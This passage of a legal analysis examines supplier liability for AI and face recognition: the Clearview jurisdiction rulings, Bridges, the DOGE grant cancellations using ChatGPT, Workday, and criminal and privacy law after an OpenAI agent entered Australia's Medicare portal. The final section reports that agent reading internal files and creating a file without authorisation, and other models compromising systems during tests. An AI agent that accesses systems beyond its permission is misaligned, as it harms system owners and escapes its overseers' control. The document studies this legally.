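The Italian regulator lost its case because a regulator in another EU country had taken over. Britain and Australia are outside the EU's one-stop-shop, so the question for their regulators was whether they could act against a company with no office in the country. Both have litigated this against Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police forces and security agencies. Clearview does not make a general-purpose model, but like many developers that do, it copies material from the public internet and cannot see how its customers use its service.

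According to the findings in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), Clearview's programs copy photographs from public web pages, along with captions, links and profile names. An algorithm turns each face into a list of numbers and stores similar faces close together. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system returns up to 120 similar faces and shows where each picture came from. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022.

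British organisations ran 721 searches during a trial that ended in March 2020, and all of Clearview's later customers were abroad. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £7,552,800. It found, among other breaches, that Clearview had no lawful basis for using people's images and had not told them it was doing so. The ICO also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it already had, as Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI* explains.

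### Monitoring that somebody else carries out

The UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, covers a company with no UK establishment if its use of personal data relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK or to monitoring their behaviour there. The ICO relied on the monitoring provision.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, ruled for Clearview. It accepted that Clearview's customers monitored people's behaviour, that Clearview's work related to that monitoring, and that the monitoring could not have happened without Clearview's database. But it held that the law did not apply, because the customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies or their contractors. The ICO did not get permission to appeal until January 2025, according to its *Information Commissioner seeks permission to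 appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023, since updated).

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025, giving two alternative reasons why Clearview's work was within the law's territorial reach.

The judges found that Clearview itself monitored people. They compared it to a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby, which they thought was monitoring even if nobody ever watched the recording. Clearview had gathered and arranged information about individuals so that customers could use it later. Before any customer searched for one man, Clearview already held pictures that suggested he was a father and showed him smoking, carrying a handgun and in police mugshots.

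The other reason matters more to companies that supply AI to others. The judges held that the law also covers a company that does no monitoring, if its use of personal data relates to monitoring by someone else. Clearview had argued that the legislators meant to cover only whoever did the monitoring. The judges replied that the text uses the phrase "the monitoring" of behaviour, not "their monitoring". They also relied on an example in EU guidelines, in which the law covers a US contractor because it maintains an app that a Canadian company designed to monitor people in the EU.

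Clearview objected that it could not know what customers did with their search results. The judges accepted that it might not know in a particular case, but found that it knew in general because it had marketed the service as a tool for investigating people. They also ruled that the company was not exempt just because few UK residents would appear in the results. The small number could affect whether a fine was proportionate, but not whether the ICO had power to act.

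### Why foreign police use was no defence

The GDPR excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law". Clearview argued that its searches were so closely tied to its customers' police work that regulating them would amount to regulating foreign governments "by the back door", though it did not claim to be a state body or an agent of one.

The judges held that the phrase refers only to powers that EU member states kept for themselves, such as national security, and not to the powers of foreign governments. International law protects those governments separately. That protection can extend to a private company acting as a state's agent or exercising its authority, but Clearview was an independent business selling a service. Its activities could also be separated from its customers' activities, since the customer uploaded a picture and Clearview then searched for matches.

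A developer that sells API access to a foreign police force would find it hard to do better than Clearview with this argument, because it would have to show that it acted for the state. Few commercial suppliers would want to claim that.

### The appeal, and what the ICO can enforce

Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026. No judgment was publicly known by early December 2026.

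Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, that its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and that the law can apply when those customers are foreign states. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, argues that the whole appeal fails if the court finds that Clearview does its own monitoring. The court could therefore rule against Clearview without deciding when a supplier is responsible for its customers' monitoring, the question developers most need settled.

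No tribunal has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law. If the ICO wins the appeal, the First-tier Tribunal must still consider the alleged breaches and the size of the fine. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO cannot collect a fine, and the company need not obey an enforcement notice, while an appeal against either is pending. More than four years after the ICO acted, neither its fine nor its deletion order has taken effect.

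The deletion order is probably the greater threat. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that the order could end its business. But Clearview has no UK establishment, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so the ICO may struggle to make the company comply even after a final victory. Slaughter and May's *London calling* finds it unsurprising that the ICO has turned to settlements in other cases to avoid long appeals.

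### Carrying on business in Australia

Australia's Privacy Act covers a foreign company that has an "Australian link", which mainly means that it carries on business there. In October 2021, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) decided that Clearview had such a link and had broken the Act. Australian police agencies had tried the service for free between October 2019 and March 2020, but none became a formal customer, according to Allens' *A tale of two OAIC investigations* (2021). Clearview then stopped accepting Australian users. It argued that it operated entirely in the United States.

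In May 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide the matter afresh, held that the Act applied. Its senior member, Damien O'Donovan, found that Clearview was carrying on business in Australia for as long as its crawler collected information from servers there, Shepparton News reported. He did not think that copying Australians' photographs from American servers was enough. Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?* notes that he dated Clearview's link to Australia from at least February 2020, although the company had no office or revenue there.

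This goes well beyond the Valve case, in which the games company had millions of Australian accounts and owned servers in Australia. It also has the odd result that a company may fall within the Act if its crawler copies a picture from an Australian school's locally hosted website, but may not if the crawler copies the same picture from a social network's American server. Because O'Donovan sat on a tribunal and not a court, his reasoning may persuade judges but does not bind them.

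Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and had failed to set up proper procedures for complying with the Privacy Act. It did not agree with the regulator that the scraping was unfair, according to Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act*.

### An order that nobody has enforced

Clearview withdrew its challenge in August 2023, before the tribunal decided what the company had to do. The OAIC's original order therefore stands in full, including the requirement that Clearview stop collecting images from people in Australia and delete those it had.

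The order gave Clearview 90 days to delete the images and imposed no fine. A commentary in Michael West Media said there was no evidence that the company had complied. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, claimed it was impossible to tell whether an image showed an Australian citizen or resident, according to InnovationAus' *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach*.

That explanation is only partly convincing. After a legal settlement concerning Illinois in May 2022, Clearview blocked photographs whose location data placed them in that state. It also stopped processing faces from websites with Illinois internet addresses or words such as "Chicago" in their links. It could have done something similar for Australia. The filter would have missed many images, since only about 2% carried location data, but it would have excluded some.

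The OAIC could have asked a federal court to enforce its order. In the OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024), Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind said she had considered whether to put more resources into the case and decided that further action was not warranted. She noted that Clearview had already faced investigations in at least three jurisdictions and an American class action. Her decision is understandable for a regulator with limited money, but it leaves a foreign company free to ignore an order if it has nothing in Australia to lose. Kind added that similar practices were becoming more common as companies developed generative AI.

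A large developer such as OpenAI or Google has more to lose than Clearview did, because defying the ICO or the OAIC would put its customers, contracts and staff in Britain and Australia at risk. Regulators are more likely to face the Clearview problem again with a small foreign developer that publishes its model weights and then leaves the market.

### How far the rulings reach general-purpose developers

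A developer that offers its own chatbot to people in Britain can fall under the UK GDPR without monitoring anybody, because it is offering them a service. The Upper Tribunal cited a 2021 Court of Appeal decision, Soriano v Forensic News, in which the judges assumed that the people whose data a company uses need not be the people it serves. On that reading, training a model on one British person's blog can relate to offering the chatbot to another. But nobody in Soriano had argued otherwise, and it is also unclear whether training relates to a service that the developer has not yet decided to offer in Britain.

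A developer that sells API access only to foreign companies would come under the law mainly through monitoring. Its training data may reveal a great deal about people's lives, but the data is not usually organised so that somebody can look up an individual. The tribunals also relied on Clearview having collected its data for one purpose, to supply its search service, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) describes the litigation as important to how AI companies can use personal data for training. The litigation is important to the ICO's power to investigate those companies, but the rulings did not decide whether any training was lawful.

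The risk grows if the developer knows that an integrator is using the model to profile people. If a foreign company built a tool that searched British residents' social media posts and sent them to the developer's API for analysis, the developer's servers would process the data of the people under surveillance, much as Clearview's do. A developer that had advertised its model for such investigations would be in a particularly weak position. If a developer had only published the model's weights, it would handle none of those requests, so the ICO would have to connect the monitoring to the original training.

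The Australian reasoning applies more easily to AI developers because it depends on where a company collects data, not on what its customers do. A developer that regularly crawls websites on Australian servers to build its products closely resembles Clearview, even if it has no Australian users.

### Which company is the controller

Once the law applies, the regulator must decide which company is responsible for each use of the data. The First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview was the controller when it built the database, which Clearview did not dispute. It held that Clearview and its customers were joint controllers of the searches, because Clearview allowed only uses that its terms permitted and both sides helped determine how each search worked.

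The ICO consulted in 2024 on who counts as the controller for generative AI and published its conclusions that December. It found that the developer is ordinarily the controller for training, whatever the terms of its contract with the company using the model. When the model stays on the developer's servers, the ICO thinks the developer and the company using it may often be joint controllers, because the developer has already made many of the choices that shape how the model handles personal data. A company that downloads open weights has more control over how it uses the model, so it is more likely to be a separate controller.

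Developers would often prefer to be processors for their API customers' data, partly because an injured person can generally claim full compensation from any joint controller. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the tribunal's reasoning needs some limit. Almost every API developer bans certain uses in its terms, and it would be strange if a ban on fraud made the developer jointly responsible for everything its customers did lawfully. Clearview went much further by designing its service for one kind of customer.

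A developer covered by the Australian Act has its own duties for the personal information it collects or holds, including information it receives through an API. The Act does not divide companies into controllers and processors.

### Australian guidance on training, and the I-MED inquiries

The OAIC published guidance on training generative AI models in October 2024, warning developers not to assume they may use personal information just because it is publicly available. Sensitive information generally requires consent, and the OAIC pointed out that many photographs contain it, such as a person's ethnicity or religion. A developer that scrapes pictures for an image model could therefore face the same complaint as Clearview, even if it never identifies a face.

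A company that wants to train on information it already holds must normally have consent, or show that people would reasonably expect the new use and that it relates to the original purpose. If this is doubtful, the OAIC advises seeking consent or offering a meaningful chance to opt out. The guidance is not binding, and O'Donovan refused to call Clearview's scraping unfair, which would help a developer that collects only ordinary text.

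The OAIC applied the Act to training data in its inquiries into I-MED, a large Australian radiology company. Between 2020 and 2022 I-MED gave patient scans and reports from fewer than 30 million imaging sessions to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, to train a diagnostic model. I-MED had replaced patients' identifiers with codes, shifted dates and removed text from the images, and its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from trying to identify anyone. In 2025 the OAIC concluded that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that they were no longer personal information, and closed its inquiries without taking action.

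These were preliminary inquiries, and Annalise.ai's model was a specialised medical one. The result is still useful to a general-purpose developer that buys datasets from hospitals or other businesses, because the supplier can remove identifying details before handing over the data. It is much less useful to a developer that scrapes the web, where names and personal stories are part of the text.

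## Government decisions made with AI: administrative law and the supplier

In the Clearview cases, regulators pursued the company that supplied a face recognition tool. Someone who objects to how the police used such a tool can instead ask a court to review the police's conduct. Judicial review ordinarily covers only the public body, because the software supplier has no official powers, made no decision that a judge could set aside, and usually owes the person affected no public-law duty. The software therefore matters mainly as evidence of how the public body made its decision.

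### Bridges: a duty the police could not pass on

South Wales Police began a trial of live face recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned crowds, and software from the Japanese company NEC compared each face with a police watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the system had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street and again outside an arena. He lost in the High Court but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The court found that police policies gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was defective.

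Bridges also succeeded on the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the force had never found out whether NEC's software was biased, without alleging that it was. The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in this argument, because nobody had firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning, since the duty exists to make authorities look for problems they do not yet know about. An authority that lacks relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it, and cannot delegate the duty.

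The force said that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that the force learned nothing about the software from the check. The force also relied on a constable who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, against 66% for men, though many of the women's false alerts involved the same two faces on the watchlist. The judges objected mainly that he had counted only people who triggered an alert. The force had deleted the data on everyone else, so it could not compare error rates between groups.

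A manager at NEC gave evidence that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not disclose its exact makeup or sources, which he called commercially sensitive. Bridges' expert, a computer scientist, answered that the force could not assess the software for bias without that information. The judges did not decide who was right. They accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force from its own duty.

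NEC was not a party to the case, and the court made no order against it. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. Schwartfeger (2020), in *AFR Technology*, nevertheless reads the judgment as a warning to technology vendors. The warning is commercial, because a supplier that refuses to help with testing may lose public-sector customers.

The supplier may not have to reveal its training data, because the judges said a police force could satisfy itself through independent verification. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's software on volunteers for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It found no statistically significant difference by sex or ethnicity at stricter match settings, but more false matches of Black people at looser ones.

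*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents *Bridges* as a case about whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. The decision puts much of that work on the government. An agency using a general-purpose model would need to test it on the agency's own task, because good results in translation reveal little about how the model ranks benefit claims. The duty is ongoing, so an agency that buys API access may need to test again whenever the developer changes the model, while an agency that runs open weights on its own computers can keep the version it tested.

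### Grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Scholars and writers' groups sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for them on 7 May 2026. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) describes how two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the president's office, chose which grants to cancel, though neither had any experience with grants.

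One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each project that the Endowment's own staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a history of the plastics industry's lobbying, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. DOGE copied the answers into the spreadsheets it used to select grants. The Endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had produced the answers.

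Every defendant was a government body or official. McMahon held that they had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that they had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the views they associated with those grants. She also held that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants, because Congress had entrusted them to the Endowment's chair. McDonald later claimed to have made the final decision, but in an email at the time he had told Fox, "it's your decision".

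The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared a grant. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented citations in a brief.

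ChatGPT's answers mattered mainly as evidence. They showed that DOGE was sorting grants by viewpoint, and the absurd ones suggested that nobody had checked them. But the cancellations would have been unlawful even if every answer had been accurate. McMahon found it just as unlawful to cancel projects with a plausible link to DEI, such as a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have generated reasons to fit what its users seemed to want. A product liability claimant might call that tendency a design defect, but her suggestion was speculative and the result did not depend on it.

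The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary, the usual complaint in American administrative law. McMahon ruled on the other grounds, so her decision does not settle how carefully an agency must check a model's answers before relying on them.

She ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and not to give the money to anyone else. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. No ruling on the appeal was publicly known by early December.

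### Robodebt: responsibility without AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not AI, but the government was responsible for it just as it would be for a system that used AI. From 2015 the welfare agency's system compared people's reported earnings with their tax records. It often spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight and demanded repayment if the figures did not match. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that this averaging alone could not establish a debt. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

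Australian social security law treats a decision made by a computer program as the decision of the department's head. Without such a provision, an automated output may not count as a decision. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. A majority of the appeal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had made up their mind. On that reasoning, a person may have no decision to challenge, and the supplier has not made one either. The government chose to run the systems in both examples, but not the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare portal in 2026.

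### Getting information from the supplier

A claimant who cannot sue the supplier may still need its information, but the agency alone can sometimes provide enough, as in the humanities case. American courts review a decision on the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to disclose more, and it handed over about 3,700 further documents. The plaintiffs did not need OpenAI's records because Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet.

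If an agency kept no record of its exchange with a model, the developer's servers could hold the only copy, and an American claimant could ask for a subpoena to obtain it. English courts can also order someone outside the case to disclose documents, but they order little disclosure of any kind in judicial review. If the agency ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have no record to disclose.

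Duties to explain decisions also put pressure on suppliers, though a supplier can often keep its secrets. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had treated them unfairly by using a private company's secret formula to judge their performance. Neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The judge thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from relying on secret scores in such important decisions, without making the company disclose its trade secrets. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although statutes and ordinary fairness often require them. Duties to explain are also harder to meet with a general-purpose model, because even its developer usually cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

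Freedom of information laws apply to public bodies, and the British Act also covers information that a supplier holds on a body's behalf. That might include a developer's logs of an agency's requests, but is unlikely to include its training data, which the developer holds for its own purposes. Both the British and American laws have exemptions for confidential business information. A government may also dispute whether a particular unit is covered. The US government told the Supreme Court that DOGE was exempt because it only gave advice, and McMahon later cited that statement as a reason DOGE could not have had the power to cancel grants.

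Procurement gives the agency more leverage, because it can make disclosure a condition of the purchase. *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a British government blog post, recommends managing the risk of bias through transparency, oversight and testing. A contract could require test results for different groups, notice before the model changes, and records of past answers. But a person harmed by a decision usually cannot enforce the contract. An agency that buys from an integrator may have no contract with the developer, so the integrator would have to obtain the same promises from the developer. A national government can bargain for these terms, but a small council will probably have to accept the developer's standard ones.

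### Whether a court can review the company itself

English courts sometimes review private bodies. In R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review a panel that policed company takeovers without statutory powers of its own, because it performed a public function and the government relied on it to do so. The court found no reason to overturn the panel's decision. The courts have been reluctant to go much further. In 1993 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club, which then regulated horse racing, because its power over the claimant came from an agreement between them.

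The case for judicial review under Datafin is weaker against a developer that sells a model to a government department than it was against the Jockey Club, because the developer regulates nobody. A claimant would have a better argument if the department had handed over the function itself, for example by paying the developer to assess benefit claims from start to finish.

The Human Rights Act 1998 also covers private bodies that perform "functions of a public nature", except when the particular act is private. The House of Lords read this narrowly in YL v Birmingham City Council (2007), holding by three to two that a private care home was not covered when it looked after residents placed there by the council. Parliament later reversed the result for publicly arranged care but did not change the general test. The equality duty in Bridges also applies to private bodies when they exercise public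 functions, so a contractor that ran face recognition operations for the police might owe the duty itself. NEC, however, only supplied software that the police operated. Australian courts have not settled whether to follow Datafin.

The American equivalent is the state action doctrine. The US Constitution binds a private company only in limited circumstances, such as when the company performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, or when it acts jointly with the government. Very few functions qualify, as the Supreme Court stressed in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), and supplying software is not one of them.

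McMahon wrote that the government and ChatGPT could not be treated as distinct actors for constitutional purposes when she was explaining why the government was responsible for ChatGPT's output. A claimant might cite this against OpenAI, but it does not follow that OpenAI is responsible for the government's decision to use ChatGPT.

### Mobley v. Workday: the supplier as an agent

American employment law goes further because federal statutes on discrimination by race, age and disability define an employer to include its agents. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

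In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let much of an AI employment discrimination lawsuit proceed. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. Lin rejected the employment agency argument and accepted the agent argument. The law firm Seyfarth notes that she therefore did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

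Lin reasoned that an employer cannot escape the law by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and that the agent who takes it over can be liable too. Mobley had plausibly alleged such a delegation by claiming that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others. He described one rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin contrasted the software he described with software that merely applies an employer's own criteria. She saw no reason to treat software that makes decisions differently from a person who makes them, since doing so would let employers avoid discrimination law by automating.

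She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and a California claim for aiding and abetting. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, which helps in a case about software.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. Under the EEOC's test, as summarised in *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, a vendor is an agent if the employer gives it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf, which may include administering a selection procedure whose results the employer relies on. Lin reached a similar result without mentioning the EEOC's brief.

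### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over who chose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for that step as low. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts share that view, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but Lin again refused to dismiss the claim. Workday also argued that California's discrimination law did not cover its screening of people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that in June Lin let the California claims proceed because of conduct at the company's headquarters in the state.

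On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

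No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone, or that it was in fact the employers' agent. In the 2024 ruling, the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as Judge Conway did with the allegations against Google. If the evidence shows that employers set the criteria and made the choices themselves, Workday could still win on the agency question.

### Could a developer be an employer's agent?

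A developer that sold its own screening service to employers would be in Workday's position. Brown gives a harder case, in which a recruitment-software company builds its hiring service on a developer's model. The applicant has no claim against the developer under the EU's product liability rules, because those rules do not cover discrimination. Under Lin's reasoning, the software company could be the employer's agent, and the applicant would have to argue that the company had passed part of the hiring function on to the developer.

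That argument is strongest if the software company sends each CV to the developer's API with little more than a request to pick the best candidates. The model then chooses between people instead of applying fixed rules, which Lin thought significant. But agency depends on one party agreeing to act for another, and the developer has agreed only to answer requests. It may not know that any of them concern jobs. The EEOC's test is whether a company administers the selection procedure, and the developer does not, because the software company designs the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The developer can also point to its terms. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, forbid customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

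A developer that helped design the screening tool, or fine-tuned a model on an employer's past hiring decisions, would find these points harder to make. The argument against the developer almost certainly fails if the model's weights are open, because the developer does nothing for the employer after release. British law is no more generous to claimants. An employer's agent can be personally liable under the Equality Act, and so can someone who knowingly helps another person to discriminate, but a developer that sells general access will rarely have that knowledge.

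Some employers use a chatbot directly, without an integrator. A manager who pasted CVs into ChatGPT and asked whom to reject would be doing much what Fox did with the grants. McMahon treated ChatGPT as a tool of the people using it, and a judge who took the same view in a hiring case would hold only the employer responsible. To sue OpenAI as an agent, the rejected applicant would need evidence that the employer had given OpenAI authority to choose staff, and a chatbot subscription would be weak evidence of that.

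## OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal: harm with no deployer in between

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to do a task with little supervision. NEC and Workday each had a customer that chose to use their software, but OpenAI had no customer here. It trained the model, set the task and ran the agent, so it is clearly the party the law should address. However, most Australian laws that might apply require an intention, personal information or a supply of goods or services, and none of these is easy to find here.

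### What the agent did and when the government found out

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it entered the portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

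OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept access afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the agent had obtained no personal details. The information the agent took has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Guardian reported that the agent also accessed three other systems in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

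OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, using an address for security reports from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The government was also slow, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay.

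In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and apologised for both the access and its response. It also promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In early October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and described new internal measures against rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Parliamentary privilege would prevent a prosecutor from relying on Kwon's testimony in court, but it would not ordinarily protect the company's published statement.

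### Criminal intent and an agent that acts on its own

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind some form of access control. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. The law firm Sparke Helmore expects intent to be difficult to prove when a model acts on its own or outside its parameters. Its article, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, discusses similar incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July. In one group of them, Anthropic's model compromised three organisations' systems during tests because of a misunderstanding about whether it had internet access.

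The other parts of the offence are easier to establish. The non-public files probably count as restricted data. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, as starting the agent plausibly did. But whoever started it had asked for research on medical spending. The Code also treats people as intending a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events, but no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI expected the agent to enter a government server without permission.

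A prosecutor could not solve this problem by attributing the AI agent's aim to OpenAI. The Code makes companies responsible for the conduct of their employees, officers and agents, but "agent" there means someone with authority to act for the company, and a model is not a legal person. Judge Lin's ruling in the Workday case would not help either, because she treated the software company, not the software, as the employers' agent.

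A better argument relies on the Code's rules about corporate fault. A company has the necessary intention if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence, and a prosecutor can prove this by showing that its corporate culture tolerated or led to breaches of the law. OpenAI's decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards, when the agent could reach other people's systems, is relevant evidence. But a company can be careless about testing without tolerating computer crime, and prosecutors have rarely used these rules.

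A more serious offence, section 477.2, covers unauthorised modification of data. The agent's test file was a modification because the Code's definition includes adding data. The prosecution would also have to prove that the defendant knew the modification was unauthorised and was reckless about whether it would impair the data or the computer. A small test file is weak evidence of recklessness, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the file at the time.

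Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Journalists asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. According to ABC News, it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law. No court has considered the question, so the decision not to prosecute does not establish that the access was lawful.

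### Privacy law when the agent takes no personal information

The Privacy Act would be easier to use against a developer than the Criminal Code, because a regulator does not have to prove that the company intended a breach. But if the agent took only program files and statistics, OpenAI did not breach the Act, because it collected no personal information. The Act's security duty applies to organisations that hold personal information, so an investigation of a leak from the portal would start with Services Australia.

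If the agent had copied patient records, OpenAI would have been in a much worse position. The Act's rules on lawful collection and on consent for sensitive information would have applied, and OpenAI has many more ties to Australia than Clearview had. OpenAI's liability would therefore have depended on which files happened to be on the server, even though its conduct would have been the same.

Since June 2025, people have also been able to sue under the Privacy Act for a serious invasion of privacy. They do not have to prove financial loss, but they must show that they could reasonably expect privacy and that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. Only individuals can bring this claim, so Services Australia could not, and no individual appears to have lost any privacy.

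A future case involving patient records would probably be about recklessness, meaning that the developer knew of a substantial risk and had no good reason to take it. In June 2026 OpenAI could have argued that it had not foreseen this behaviour. Developers will find that harder to argue now, after the Medicare incident, the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases. Sparke Helmore doubts that individuals could get evidence of what an AI company did, though it notes they could ask a court for documents through discovery or a subpoena.

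A negligence claim requires loss, but not intent or personal information. Services Australia could claim the cost of investigating the breach as its loss. But Australian courts are cautious about awarding compensation for purely financial loss, and OpenAI could reply that the agency would have had to repair the weakness anyway. The Australian Consumer Law adds little, because OpenAI supplied nothing to the agency. The law's ban on misleading conduct might apply if OpenAI had told Australians that it ran such tests under strict control, as California alleges OpenAI told the Californian public. No regulator is known to have brought that claim in Australia.

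### Duties to report and evidence held overseas

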